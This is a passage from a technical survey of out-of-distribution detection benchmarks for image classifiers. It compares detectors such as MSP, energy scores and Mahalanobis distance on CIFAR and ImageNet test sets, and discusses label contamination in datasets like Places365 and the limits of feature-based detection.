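Outlier Exposure, by contrast, scored only 76.4% and 75.2% for CIFAR-10, and the paper concluded that extra data "seems not necessary". But the outliers were the whole Tiny ImageNet training set, which includes dogs, cats and other CIFAR-10 classes, so training penalised the network for being confident about some of the classes it was supposed to recognise. The CIFAR-100 classifier's accuracy fell to 51.4%, which suggests that this harmed it substantially. The low scores are more surprising because the outliers also shared classes with a near-OOD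 test set, which should have made that test too easy.

A year later, in OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues used outliers from 597 other ImageNet classes. Outlier Exposure then scored 94.8% and 96.0% on CIFAR-10, and its accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 76.8%. Zhang and colleagues also fixed bugs in the shared code, so the new outliers may not explain the whole change.

For CIFAR-100, the near-OOD AUROC of the energy score also rose, from 71.3% to 80.9%. The old figure looks like an error, because the maximum logit had scored 81.0% on the same test and the two scores are closely related. With a hundred classes, the energy score exceeds the largest logit by at most log(100), or 4.6. For CIFAR-10, the near-OOD AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose from 66.5% to 84.2%. The first version ran each method only once, but variation between training runs is unlikely to explain so large a change, because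 the standard deviation over three runs in v1.5 was 2.4 points.

### The protocol in version 1.5

Version 1.5 kept the ResNet-18 and the 100 epochs but repeated each training run three times. It assigned the images as follows.

| Use | CIFAR-10 classifier | CIFAR-100 classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Near-OOD test | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet |
| Far-OOD test | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | The same four |
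| Unknown images for tuning | 1,000 from 20 other Tiny ImageNet classes | The same |
| Outliers for training, if a method needs them | 597 other ImageNet classes | The same |

The protocol uses 1,000 of the 10,000 CIFAR test images for tuning and the other 9,000 for testing. It removes 1,305 images from Places365 because they show known classes. The near-OOD and far-OOD figures are unweighted averages over datasets, so SVHN counts as much as the much smaller textures dataset.

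The tuning images share no classes with the test images, but they come from the same source as Tiny ImageNet. Tuning may therefore suit a method's settings better to shrunken photographs than to digits. For CIFAR-10, ODIN's AUROC on SVHN was 84.6%, compared with 91.5% for MSP, although the protocol doesn't show whether the tuning images caused the gap.

Ahmed and Courville had recommended withholding classes from a single dataset. Zhang and colleagues agreed that this suits the study of near-OOD detection, but objected that training on six CIFAR-10 classes and testing on the other four makes the problem too small to be realistic. Training on one whole CIFAR dataset and using the other for unseen classes keeps the image source the same without giving up any classes.

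### Results with identical classifiers

The table gives the AUROC for a selection of methods.

| Method | CIFAR-10: near | CIFAR-10: far | CIFAR-100: near | CIFAR-100: far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0% | 90.7% | 80.3% | 77.8% |
| Maximum logit | 87.5% | 91.1% | 81.1% | 79.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6% | 93.0% | 80.2% | 82.4% |
| ASH | 75.3% | 78.5% | 78.2% | 80.6% |
| GradNorm | 54.9% | 57.6% | 70.1% | 69.1% |
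| RotPred | 92.7% | 96.6% | 76.4% | 88.4% |
| LogitNorm | 92.3% | 96.7% | 78.5% | 81.5% |
| Outlier Exposure | 94.8% | 96.0% | 88.3% | 81.4% |

The methods from MSP to GradNorm are post-hoc, so they all use the same trained networks, which average 95.06% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 77.25% on CIFAR-100. Their near-OOD results for CIFAR-10 still range from 54.9% to 90.6%, so a poor choice of score can lead to poor detection even when the classifier is accurate.

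GradNorm measures how strongly the last layer's weights would change if training pushed the prediction towards equal probabilities. For the weight that connects feature i to class j, this gradient is

(p_j − 1/k) × z_i,

where p_j is the probability of class j, k is the number of classes and z_i is the feature. Adding up the absolute values over all the weights gives the total deviation from equal probabilities multiplied by the total size of the features. Once the network is confident, the deviation hardly varies, and the score depends mainly on the features. GradNorm's result suggests that their total size says little about whether an image is unfamiliar to these CIFAR-10 networks. This need not contradict the finding that known images have longer feature vectors, because length is based on squares and gives more weight to a few large features.

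RotPred and LogitNorm change the training but use no outliers. RotPred also trains the network to predict how far an image has been rotated, and LogitNorm scales the logits to a fixed length during training. With CIFAR-10, both did slightly better than Outlier Exposure on far-OOD images. With CIFAR-100, RotPred had the best far-OOD result of all the methods tested, but its near-OOD result was almost four points below MSP's.

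No method did best everywhere. ASH, which removes most of the activations in a late layer and simplifies the rest, scored 78.5% on far-OOD images for CIFAR-10 and 95.7% for ImageNet. GradNorm scored 57.6% and 90.3% on the same two tests. Zhang and colleagues say there is no clear winner partly because testing has been inconsistent, since a method's designers may have checked it on only one kind of dataset. Someone choosing a detector for a new classifier could not safely rely on a ranking from either benchmark.

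The maximum logit was the best of the twenty post-hoc methods on the hardest comparison, near-OOD images for CIFAR-100. It beat MSP, proposed in 2016, by less than one point.

### SVHN and Places365 separately

An average over four datasets can hide large differences between them. *Neuron Activation Coverage* (2023) followed the OpenOOD protocol and reported each dataset separately. Its AUROCs for SVHN and Places365 are below.

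| Detector | CIFAR-10: SVHN | CIFAR-10: Places365 | CIFAR-100: SVHN | CIFAR-100: Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 91.5% | 88.9% | 78.4% | 79.2% |
| Nearest neighbours | 92.7% | 91.8% | 84.2% | 79.4% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 91.8% | 91.5% | 84.9% | 83.4% |
| ASH | 73.5% | 79.9% | 85.6% | 78.8% |
| GradNorm | 53.9% | 60.5% | 77.0% | 69.7% |
| Gram | 91.5% | 60.4% | 95.6% | 46.4% |
| NAC-UE | 96.1% | 91.9% | 92.4% | 73.1% |

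Gram checks for unusual combinations of features at several depths of the network, and such combinations describe texture well. For CIFAR-100, it was the best of these detectors on house numbers (SVHN) but worse than guessing on scenes (Places365), so its far-OOD average of 73.4% is not representative of either result.

NAC-UE, the paper's own method, records which states each neuron takes on the training images and flags images that produce rare states. It had the best far-OOD average for CIFAR-100, 87.0%, among the post-hoc methods the paper compared, but was six points below MSP on Places365. The paper attributes this to the CIFAR-100 classifier's low accuracy, which could make its neurons less stable. But with the same classifier, NAC-UE scored 92.4% on SVHN and MSP scored 79.2% on Places365. A likelier explanation is that NAC-UE combines shallow and deep layers, and the shallow ones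 respond to an image's style. That would help it detect SVHN's house numbers, which look unlike CIFAR-100 pictures, more than Places365's scenes, which are ordinary photographs.

For CIFAR-10, Places365 was about as hard to detect as Tiny ImageNet, although the protocol counts Places365 as far-OOD and Tiny ImageNet as near-OOD. MSP scored 88.9% on both, and nearest neighbours scored 91.8% on Places365 and 91.6% on Tiny ImageNet.

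### When far-OOD images are harder

For CIFAR-100, 16 of the 34 methods in the main comparison did worse on far-OOD than on near-OOD images. For CIFAR-10, only two did, one of them by 0.03 points. Outlier Exposure did worse on CIFAR-100's far-OOD images because the outliers it trains on resemble Tiny ImageNet, which is a near-OOD set. MSP trains on no outliers, but its AUROC on each of the four far-OOD sets, from 76.1% on MNIST to 79.2% on Places365, was also below its near-OOD average of 80.3%.

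The protocol sorts the CIFAR test sets by how different the images look to people. MSP uses only the classifier's outputs, and the classifier may give one of a hundred classes a much higher probability than the rest for a digit or a patch of texture that looks nothing like the training images. Detectors that compare features directly tended to score higher on far-OOD images, as expected. Nearest neighbours scored 80.2% on near-OOD images and 82.4% on far-OOD images, and the relative Mahalanobis distance scored 80.2% and 82.9%. This fits the idea that the features contain evidence of unusual appearance that is lost in the softmax probabilities.

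### Known classes left among the scenes

Places365 images that show CIFAR-100 classes could also lower the far-OOD scores. In 2021, Yang and colleagues found 1,305 images that show CIFAR-10 classes and 2,727 that show CIFAR-100 classes. OpenOOD's first version removed 1,305 images from both tests, and in version 1.5 the far-OOD group for CIFAR-100 is described as the same as for CIFAR-10. By this description, the CIFAR-100 test keeps many images of forests, mountains and bridges, all CIFAR-100 classes, and leaves out images of dogs and airplanes, which a CIFAR-100 classifier never learned.

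Some scenes may show classes from both datasets, so between 1,422 and 2,727 known scenes remain in the test, or 4% to 8% of the 35,195 images. For a detector at MSP's level, these scenes would lower the Places365 result by little more than two points and the far-OOD average by about half a point, which is too little to explain MSP's 2.5-point reversal.

The first version removed 1,207 images from Tiny ImageNet for CIFAR-10 and 2,502 for CIFAR-100. Version 1.5 mentions only 1,203 removed images. If it used this shorter list for CIFAR-100 as well, the near-OOD test also contains images from known classes, and the true reversal would be slightly larger.

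Other papers use different versions of Places365. *Adaptive Hierarchical Graph Cut for Multi-granularity Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) counts all 2,727 scenes as known images that a CIFAR-100 detector should accept. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) describes a subset of 10,000 images as the common choice. *Energy-based Hopfield Boosting for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) reports horses, cars, dogs, trucks and airplanes among the 100 scenes that its CIFAR-10 detector rated most familiar. A difference of a point or two between papers' "Places365" results may therefore come from the choice of images.

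### Newer methods under the same protocol

Later papers have reported new methods alongside OpenOOD's figures. *WeiPer* (2024) makes many slightly altered copies of the last layer's weights and checks whether the outputs they produce for an image are distributed like those for the training images. It used the three CIFAR-10 networks that the OpenOOD team released, so its comparison with older post-hoc methods is unusually well controlled. *RankOOD* (2025) trains a classifier to use the order in which it ranks the classes, and its results table includes CRAFT, another method that involves training.

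| Near-OOD AUROC | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Best post-hoc method in OpenOOD v1.5 | 90.6% | 81.1% |
| Best method trained without outliers in OpenOOD v1.5 | 92.7% | 80.9% |
| NAC-UE | 90.9% | – |
| WeiPer | 90.5% | – |
| RankOOD | 90.2% | 80.7% |
| CRAFT | 91.1% | 80.9% |

None of the newer methods beats the best older result on either dataset. RotPred, from 2019, still leads them on CIFAR-10 by more than a point. WeiPer is level with nearest neighbours. It reached 93.1% on far-OOD images, but its lead of 0.2 points there is smaller than the variation between networks. NAC-UE improved more clearly on far-OOD images, reaching 94.6%, but LogitNorm had already reached 96.7% by changing the training.

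On CIFAR-100, RankOOD lowered the near-OOD FPR95 to 52.6%, from 61.2% for nearest neighbours, an improvement that barely shows in their AUROCs, which differ by only half a point. Under OpenOOD v1.5's definition of FPR95, RankOOD would still wrongly flag more than half of the known images when catching 95% of the unknown ones.

### Papers that kept the older tests

Some researchers adopted only part of the protocol. *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement* (2023) followed OpenOOD v1.5 for ImageNet but kept a DenseNet and six older test sets for CIFAR, so that its results could be compared with those of earlier post-hoc papers. These sets include the resized LSUN images that Zhang and colleagues had excluded. *DAVIS* (2026) still uses the same six sets for CIFAR-10.

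In *DAVIS*, a version of ASH called ASH-S scores 98.4% on SVHN, compared with 73.5% for ASH under the OpenOOD protocol. The gap is more likely to come from the variant of ASH, its settings or the way the networks were trained than from easier digits, because MSP scores about the same in both papers, 92.4% and 91.5%. *DAVIS* re-ran the older methods with the settings recommended in their own papers, whereas OpenOOD chose settings using its Tiny ImageNet images. ASH's poor result on CIFAR-10 therefore partly reflects OpenOOD's set-up.

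MSP's FPR95 on SVHN is 60.4% in *DAVIS* and 25.8% under the OpenOOD protocol, although the AUROCs are similar. A gap this wide would be unsurprising if *DAVIS* treats known images as the positives. OpenOOD treated known images as the positives in its 2022 definition of AUPR, then switched to unknown images in v1.5.

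## ImageNet against Places365 and the search for cleaner tests

The CIFAR benchmarks use 32×32-pixel images and at most 100 classes, while deployed systems usually receive larger images of far more kinds of things. Researchers still favoured the small datasets. In *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues (2023) counted the datasets used in 63 papers from 2015 to 2021 and found CIFAR-10 in 87%, SVHN in 57% and Places365 in 17%.

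Huang and Li (2021), in *MOS*, doubted that methods developed on small datasets would work for ImageNet. They trained a ResNet on random selections of ImageNet classes, with 700 images per class, and used MSP to detect unknown images. With known images as the positives, the FPR95 rose from 17.3% with 50 classes to 76.9% with all 1,000. One likely reason is that having more known classes gives an unknown image more chances to resemble one.

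### Four test sets for ImageNet

Huang and Li assembled unknown images from four existing collections. Their iNaturalist selection covers 110 kinds of plant that are not ImageNet classes. They also chose 50 nature-related categories from SUN and 50 categories from Places365, looking for ones that ImageNet lacks. They sampled 10,000 images from each of these three selections and added all 5,640 images from Textures.

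Their own detector, MOS, divides the 1,000 classes into eight groups, such as animals, plants and artifacts. Each group has its own softmax and an extra class called "others". During training, a picture of a dog counts as "dog" in the animal group and as "others" in the remaining seven. An unfamiliar image should therefore get a high probability of "others" in every group, and the score is

S(x) = −min over groups k of p_k(others | x).

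If an image of a dog gets 2% for "others" in the animal group and at least 95% in every other group, the minimum is 2% and the detector accepts the image. If the lowest "others" score for a desert scene is 85%, the detector flags it. The table gives FPR95 for MOS and three earlier scores. KL matching compares an image's softmax probabilities with the typical probabilities for each class.

| Detector | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures |
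|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 63.7% | 80.0% | 81.4% | 82.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 96.3% | 88.4% | 89.8% | 52.2% |
| KL matching | 27.4% | 67.5% | 72.6% | 49.7% |
| MOS | 9.3% | 40.6% | 49.5% | 60.4% |

MOS lost this lead on the ImageNet test sets of OpenOOD v1.5, where Zhang and colleagues used a different network. Its AUROC was 72.9% on near-OOD images and 82.8% on far-OOD images, about three points below MSP on both.

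The four test sets stayed in use longer than the detector. Huang and Li had released their data and code, and anyone with a ready-made ImageNet classifier could run the test without training a network. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) still used all four, alongside four others.

### ImageNet objects in the Places images

Huang and Li compared lists of class names, which can't show what else is in a photograph. Their Places categories include hayfields and corn fields, although "hay" and "corn" are ImageNet classes.

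Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) inspected the Places images in *In or Out?* and found that 59.5% of those clear enough to judge showed something from an ImageNet class. Some of this contamination is categorical, because the Places category itself overlaps with an ImageNet class, as with hayfields. The rest is incidental, such as an object from an ImageNet class appearing in a landscape.

Contamination on this scale makes FPR95 hard to interpret. Suppose 59.5% of the Places images show known classes, and a detector accepts 95% of those and correctly flags every other image. This excellent detector would have an FPR95 of 56.5%, worse than the 49.5% that Huang and Li reported for MOS. To get below 56.5%, a detector has to reject more than 5% of the scenes that contain known objects. That may be reasonable when the object is small and in the background, but it is a mistake when a known class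 such as hay fills most of the picture.

The errors also affect some detectors more than others. A network that is better at recognising ImageNet objects will accept more of the contaminated images, and the test counts each of these as a mistake. Contamination can therefore hide part of a better network's advantage, and Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that it heavily distorts the evaluation of detectors.

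Their replacement, NINCO, has 5,879 images from 64 classes, and they checked every image by hand for ImageNet objects. A detector that accepts a NINCO image is therefore much more likely to have made a real mistake. The high error rate that Müller and Hein later found for SwinV2 on NINCO is strong evidence of a weak detector, while a similar rate on Places could be mostly due to wrong labels.

In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues leave Places and SUN out of the ImageNet tests but keep Places365 for CIFAR. Their near-OOD sets are NINCO and SSB-hard, and their far-OOD sets are iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O, a selection from Google's Open Images. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 classes of the larger ImageNet and comes from research on open-set recognition. Bitterwolf and colleagues had warned that open-set test sets also contained known classes, so dropping Places probably did not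 remove all the contamination.

In a 2026 paper mainly about ranking zero-shot detectors, de la Jara and colleagues found an image that appears in both Places and ImageNet. They also compared the older test sets with ImageNet by visual similarity. Between 93.7% and 99.3% of the supposedly unknown images passed a similarity threshold that 95% of ImageNet images pass. These "far" images are therefore not visually remote from ImageNet, but they do not necessarily show known classes, since a photograph of an unknown plant can look much like one of a known plant.

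### New classes from the same source

NINCO removes known objects, but its images come from outside ImageNet, so a detector might still pick up differences in how people collected them. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) tried to remove this cue as well by taking unknown images from ImageNet-21K. The 1,000 standard classes come from this larger collection, so the known and unknown images were collected through the same process.

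Classes in ImageNet-21K form a hierarchy based on WordNet, so a class outside the standard 1,000 can still contain pictures of known things. The team first removed the 1,000 classes and all their ancestors and descendants. This excludes "frozen dessert", for example, because it includes the known class "ice cream". They also removed every kind of organism, because WordNet mixes biological and everyday categories. For instance, "herbivore" contains pictures of cattle, a known class, but WordNet does not link the two.

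A third rule addressed the possibility that a classifier might learn broader classes than its labels. A network trained only to separate dogs from vehicles may in effect learn "animal" and "vehicle", so it is unclear whether a cat counts as new. The team used WordNet to find the broadest classes that would still separate the 1,000 known ones, and excluded everything inside them.

They then spent 20 hours comparing the remaining classes with known ones by eye. Violas look almost exactly like violins in a photograph, and nearly every picture labelled "aqualung" shows a scuba diver, which is a known class. After another six hours of checking individual images, they had 31,807 images from 637 classes. As a result of this filtering, the set contains no new animals or plants. It therefore can't be used to test whether a classifier would notice an undescribed species, which was one of Ahmed and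 Courville's reasons for wanting tests of new classes.

Newer detectors lost their advantage over MSP on ImageNet-OOD. The table gives average AUROCs over 13 convolutional networks. The last column replaces the ordinary known images with ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys and other renditions of known classes. A detector of new classes should rank ImageNet-R images above those in ImageNet-OOD. ViM combines the logits with a measure of how far an image's features lie outside the directions in which training features mostly vary. ReAct limits unusually large features before computing the energy score.

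| Detector | ImageNet and OpenImage-O | ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 48.0% |
| Maximum logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 40.4% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 38.9% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 35.9% |
| ASH-B | 90.1% | 79.5% | 46.2% |
| ReAct | 82.7% | 63.4% | 35.0% |

ASH-B, a version of ASH, beat MSP by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O but was slightly worse than MSP on ImageNet-OOD. None of the nine detectors in the full comparison beat MSP by as much as one point on ImageNet-OOD. The two datasets also contain different classes, so the change of image source may not explain the whole difference. The results in the last column are harder to attribute to different classes, because every detector usually rated a painting or toy of a known class as less familiar than an ordinary photograph of a new one. MSP made this mistake least often.

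### The zoomed ostrich

A photograph of an ostrich, a known class, shows how this can happen. A ResNet-50 labelled it correctly with about 100% confidence, and MSP, Energy, ViM and ReAct all rated it as more familiar than 99% of the images in ImageNet-OOD. When the team zoomed in on the bird, the network still labelled it correctly, with 98% confidence, and MSP still ranked the picture above 95.3% of the unknown images. Energy ranked it above only 83.7%, ViM above 61.6% and ReAct above 61.4%.

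A single picture could be an exception, so Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky also compared many images at once. They divided ImageNet-R, which contains renditions of known classes, and ImageNet-OOD, which contains new classes, into 100 subsets each by distance to the nearest ImageNet picture. They measured distance in the features of a separate network trained without labels on a different image collection. At similar distances, Energy, ViM and ReAct flagged the renditions more readily than the new classes. The comparison depends on this distance measure, which may give style too little weight.

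The team also applied the detectors to five ResNet-50 networks with random parameters. An untrained network has no known classes, so the scores should not separate one group of ImageNet pictures from another. On ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was close to 50%, as expected. But blur and noise changed the scores even though the networks had learned nothing. The detectors flagged heavily blurred pictures as unfamiliar and rated noisy ones as more familiar than the originals.

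The paper also explains why the maximum logit can do better than MSP at detecting new classes and worse at preventing errors. For error prevention, only images that the network labels correctly count as familiar. On ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD, MSP then scored 86.9%, against 84.1% for the maximum logit. The two methods ranked the new classes almost identically. The maximum logit gained its small lead in new-class detection by giving higher scores to ImageNet pictures that the network had mislabelled. This improves its result on the usual test because those pictures belong to known classes, but a user would rather be warned about them.

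### Degrees of novelty

All these tests require a yes-or-no answer about whether an image is new. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Long, Zhang and colleagues compare this with the ancient puzzle of how many grains of sand one can remove from a heap before it stops being a heap. For example, ImageNet-1K has a class called "African elephant", and ImageNet-21K also has "African bush elephant". A benchmark based on labels would treat the African bush elephant as unknown. The paper instead measures how far each image is from the known ones.

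The measurement uses CLIP's shared feature space for images and text. The features mix an image's subject with its style, so the researchers trained a rotation that moves information about the subject into the first half of the vector and information about the style into the second. They trained it on text alone, because text is easy to edit. "A sketch of a dog" and "a photo of a dog" should be close in the first half and far apart in the second, and the reverse should hold for "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a car". The same rotation then applies to images, and the semantic shift of an image x is

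D_sem(x) = min over ImageNet-1K images z of dist(x_sem, z_sem).

The formula for covariate shift is the same but uses the other half of the vector. The researchers divided each scale into eight levels, sorting the ImageNet-21K images into a grid of 64 groups. They tested detectors on a ResNet-50.

For most detectors, the AUROC was nearly 40 points higher at the largest semantic shift than at the smallest. MSP gained an average of 5.6 points per level, and nearest neighbours gained 6.6. GradNorm gained only 1.3, and RankFeat, which removes the dominant component from a layer's features, gained 0.8. Long and colleagues suggest that the last two methods respond to low-level details that CLIP's features do not capture.

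More unusual styles had a smaller effect, and usually made new classes slightly harder to detect. This seems to contradict the results on ImageNet-OOD, but Long and colleagues changed the style of images that were all nominally unknown, whereas Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky checked whether detectors wrongly flagged known classes. ImageNet-21K also contains few drastic changes of style. When Long and colleagues generated synthetic images in styles such as paper cut-outs, many detectors flagged the most extreme styles more often.

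The 40-point gain also needs careful interpretation because many images at the lowest levels show what most people would call a known class, so it is reasonable for a detector to accept them. The grid shows that most scores follow the content of an image to some degree, but it doesn't establish the level at which a detector should start flagging images.

### Labels by meaning instead of by dataset

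Recalcati and colleagues wanted to tag social media pictures by scene, so they reversed the usual roles and made Places365 the known dataset and ImageNet the unknown one. A scene classifier may label an ImageNet picture of an alp "mountain" and one of a mountain tent "campsite". Most users would accept both labels, but a test that treats every ImageNet image as unknown counts them as errors.

The team therefore decided class by class. One version of their benchmark measures how closely each ImageNet class is connected to a Places365 class in WordNet. Depending on the threshold, between 56 and 140 ImageNet classes count as known. But WordNet misses many links between objects and scenes, such as the one between a bed and a bedroom. For another version, people reviewed the 1,000 classes and marked 356 as known. This version also includes images from SUN on both sides, so a detector can't rely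 on the source of a picture.

The table gives AUROCs for a ResNet-50 trained on Places365. OODL fits a separate model of normal data to features from one of the network's layers.

| Unknown images | MSP | Maximum logit | OODL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 94.8% | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| ImageNet, without the 32 classes shared by name | 64.4% | 69.8% | 71.3% |
| ImageNet, strictest WordNet version | 62.3% | 66.3% | 69.5% |
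| ImageNet and SUN, labelled by hand | 69.6% | 75.9% | 67.5% |

SVHN was far easier to detect than any of the ImageNet sets. Its ranking of methods is also misleading, since OODL came first on SVHN and last on the hand-labelled set. Recalcati and colleagues caution that the hand labels may reward some of the network's mistakes. For instance, the classifier often assigned pets to "veterinarian's office", and the labellers may have accepted such links too readily. The benchmark still labels whole classes rather than individual images, although two photographs of a bed can show very different places.

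### Known classes in an unfamiliar style

In full-spectrum detection, which Yang and colleagues proposed in 2022, a detector must accept altered images of known classes, such as a toy dog from ImageNet-R or a foggy street, and still reject new classes. One of their benchmarks uses a classifier trained on MNIST's handwritten digits and counts SVHN's house numbers as known, because they are also digits. When the classifier is trained on CIFAR-10, the same SVHN images count as new, and the detector should flag them. The energy score failed on the MNIST benchmark, accepting nearly every image.

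Their own score, SEM, tries to cancel the effect of style. It fits one density model to the network's late features, which reflect both content and style, and another to simple statistics of the first layer, which mostly reflect style. The score is the difference between the two log densities,

log p(x) − log p(x_n),

where x stands for the late features and x_n for the first-layer statistics. If content and style vary independently, only the content remains. That assumption is doubtful for photographs, since ships usually appear on water.

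Zhang and colleagues brought the idea to ImageNet by adding three sets to the known images: ImageNet-R, damaged pictures from ImageNet-C, and ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set for the same classes. The unknown images stayed the same, so any fall in AUROC comes from the added known images. SHE compares an image's features with a stored pattern for the predicted class.

| Detector | Near-OOD: standard | Near-OOD: full-spectrum | Far-OOD: standard | Far-OOD: full-spectrum |
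|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.0% | 60.8% | 85.2% | 72.3% |
| GradNorm | 73.0% | 62.7% | 90.3% | 83.5% |
| SHE | 73.8% | 61.2% | 90.9% | 83.0% |
| MOS | 72.9% | 66.2% | 82.8% | – |

Most detectors lost more than ten points on near-OOD images. MOS lost the least, perhaps because a toy dog still looks like some kind of animal even when its breed is unclear. Training the network with AugMix, which blends distorted copies of each image, raised SHE from 61.2% to 69.7%, the best near-OOD result in the comparison.

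Zhang and colleagues argue that flagging altered images wastes the classifier's ability to generalise, because users would ignore its answers on those images. This is convincing where the answers are right, but the ordinary ResNet-50 labelled only 54.4% of the full-spectrum known images correctly, compared with 76.2% of the standard ones. If the network mistakes a blurred dog for a fox, flagging the image protects the user, but the test counts the flag as an error.

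### Unknown images inside ImageNet

Recent papers mix old and new test sets. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses the newer NINCO and ImageNet-OOD alongside the older ImageNet-O, whose images a ResNet-50 had confidently mistaken for known classes. ImageNet-O includes the class "pastry dough", although "dough" is a known class.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, September 2026) found unknown images in ImageNet's own validation set. One picture labelled "electric ray" shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish that is not an ImageNet class. These images went through the same search and selection as the known ones, so a detector can't use their source to tell them apart.

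The team started with 2,597 validation images to which an earlier relabelling project had assigned no ImageNet class. Two people examined each image using a description from GPT-5.4, a reverse image search and lists of similar classes. They kept an image only if they could name what it showed and found no ImageNet object in it. A third person helped settle disagreements.

Only 655 images passed, covering 522 kinds of thing. Another 962 showed a known class, and 980 were too unclear to decide. Even among the 474 images that the earlier annotators had explicitly placed outside ImageNet, 197 contained a known object. Careful people therefore often disagree about whether an image is new, which limits how clean any such benchmark can be.

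Rozumnyi and colleagues tried 21 detectors on each of eight supervised networks. The best of these combinations used DINOv3, a large network pre-trained without labels, with a relative Mahalanobis distance on length-scaled features. It still accepted 64.4% of the unknown images when set to accept 95% of the known ones. No combination got below 51%, even with vision-language models such as CLIP. With EVA02-L, a strong supervised network, the lowest error rate was 3.8 times as high as on NINCO.

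The people who checked ImageNet's labels got every one of these images wrong, so the images are not typical of what a classifier will be given. More than half show a close relative of the class on their original label, such as another breed or a related species. The training set probably contains similar mistakes, so a network may have learned from other pictures of barbs that they are electric rays. In that case, its confidence comes partly from mislabelled training images.

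## Whether a classifier can flag what it was never taught

Larger networks were only modestly better at rejecting the unknown images hidden in ImageNet's validation set. Rozumnyi and colleagues found that moving from a ResNet-50 to the far larger DINOv3, with the best detector for each, lowered the share of these images accepted from 80.2% to 64.4%. Li and colleagues argued in 2025 that better scores and larger networks can't fully solve this problem, because training a classifier only on known classes doesn't encourage it to learn what would identify a new one.

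### What training rewards

Training optimises a network only to separate its training classes. To tell cars from trucks, it can use any visible difference between them, such as height or the shape of the front. A dog differs from both in obvious ways, but training does not require the network to represent those differences. If a picture of a dog produces feature values typical of a truck, it will lie close to the trucks in feature space. The logits will also favour "truck", because the final layer computes them from the same features.

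Li and colleagues conclude that the usual scores measure the wrong things. A detector needs to estimate whether an image comes from a different distribution. The Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours measure whether the image's features are unusual, while MSP and other scores based on logits measure whether the network is unsure which known label to assign. Unusual features or an uncertain label often do indicate a different distribution, but not always. Both kinds of score can miss a dog, an unseen class, if the network gives it the features of a truck and confidently labels it as one. Scores based on logits can also wrongly flag an ImageNet photograph of a desk with a monitor on it, because both objects are known classes and the network is unsure which label to choose.

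### Dogs among cats and trucks

In the paper's simplest example of the failure, a ResNet-18 trained on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) labelled 95% of test images from these classes correctly. But when the unknown images were dogs, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. In a plot of the two main directions in feature space, the dogs overlap almost entirely with the cats. In a similar test, a small network trained on automobiles and trucks labelled dogs as trucks, with about the same confidence as for real trucks.

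These experiments show that the failure can happen, but not that it is typical. A cat is the closest match to a dog among CIFAR-10's classes, and a network with two or three classes needs to learn few differences. When Wang and colleagues trained on six CIFAR-10 classes and withheld the other four, MSP reached an AUROC of 91.8%. A network that learns more classes must represent more differences, and some of these also help it separate new classes.

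Even for networks trained on all of ImageNet, scores based on logits did about as well as chance at flagging striped textures, which often received confident labels. Li and colleagues also used human annotations to find ImageNet images with several valid labels. If "desk" and "monitor" have equal logits far above the rest, softmax gives each about 50%, so the image's MSP is low even though both labels are valid. When only images with several valid labels were the known group, the AUROC against ImageNet-OOD was about 60%.

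### What a linear probe can recover

A low AUROC could mean that the features contain no information about the new class, or that the score doesn't use that information. To separate these explanations, Li and colleagues train a linear probe, a classifier that adds up the features with learned weights. Unlike an ordinary detector, the probe learns from both known and unknown images. They then measure its AUROC on held-out images from the same two groups. They call the shortfall from 100% irreducible error, meaning error that no score computed from those features can remove. For their largest model, a version of DINOv2 pre-trained on 142 million images, this error was still above 5% on ImageNet-OOD.

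This reasoning is right that no score based on the features can separate a known image from an unknown one if their features are identical. But a linear probe may miss differences that another method could use. Suppose there is only one feature, and its value is −1 for half of the known images, 1 for the other half and 0 for unknown images. A linear probe can only rank images by this value, in either direction, so its AUROC is 50%, while distance to the nearest class mean separates the groups perfectly. The 5% is therefore an estimate, and a non-linear detector could do better. It also covers only the final features, and earlier layers may retain other information. Labelling mistakes in the datasets could account for some of the 5%.

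The best ordinary detectors also fell well short of the probe. Li and colleagues attribute much of this gap to irrelevant features, which the relative Mahalanobis distance was meant to cancel. For four ImageNet networks, they kept only the main directions in which known and unknown images varied, choosing the number of directions that gave the best result. This raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than ten points on average. But the directions that helped with ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of textures and of iNaturalist's plants and animals, so a user who doesn't know which kinds of unknown images will appear can't choose the right directions in advance.

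Suppose an image has 100 independent features, each with mean 0 and variance 1 for known images, and unknown images differ only in having a mean of 3 on one feature. A probe that has learned to use that feature gets an AUROC of 98%. Scoring images by their distance from the mean gives 97% on that feature alone, but only about 67% over all 100 features, because random variation in the other 99 obscures the difference. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) proves a general version of this result for a detector that fits one Gaussian to the known data. If unknown data have the same covariance but a different mean, the AUROC depends on how far the mean has moved, scaled by the covariance, and not on the direction.

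### Why house numbers are easier

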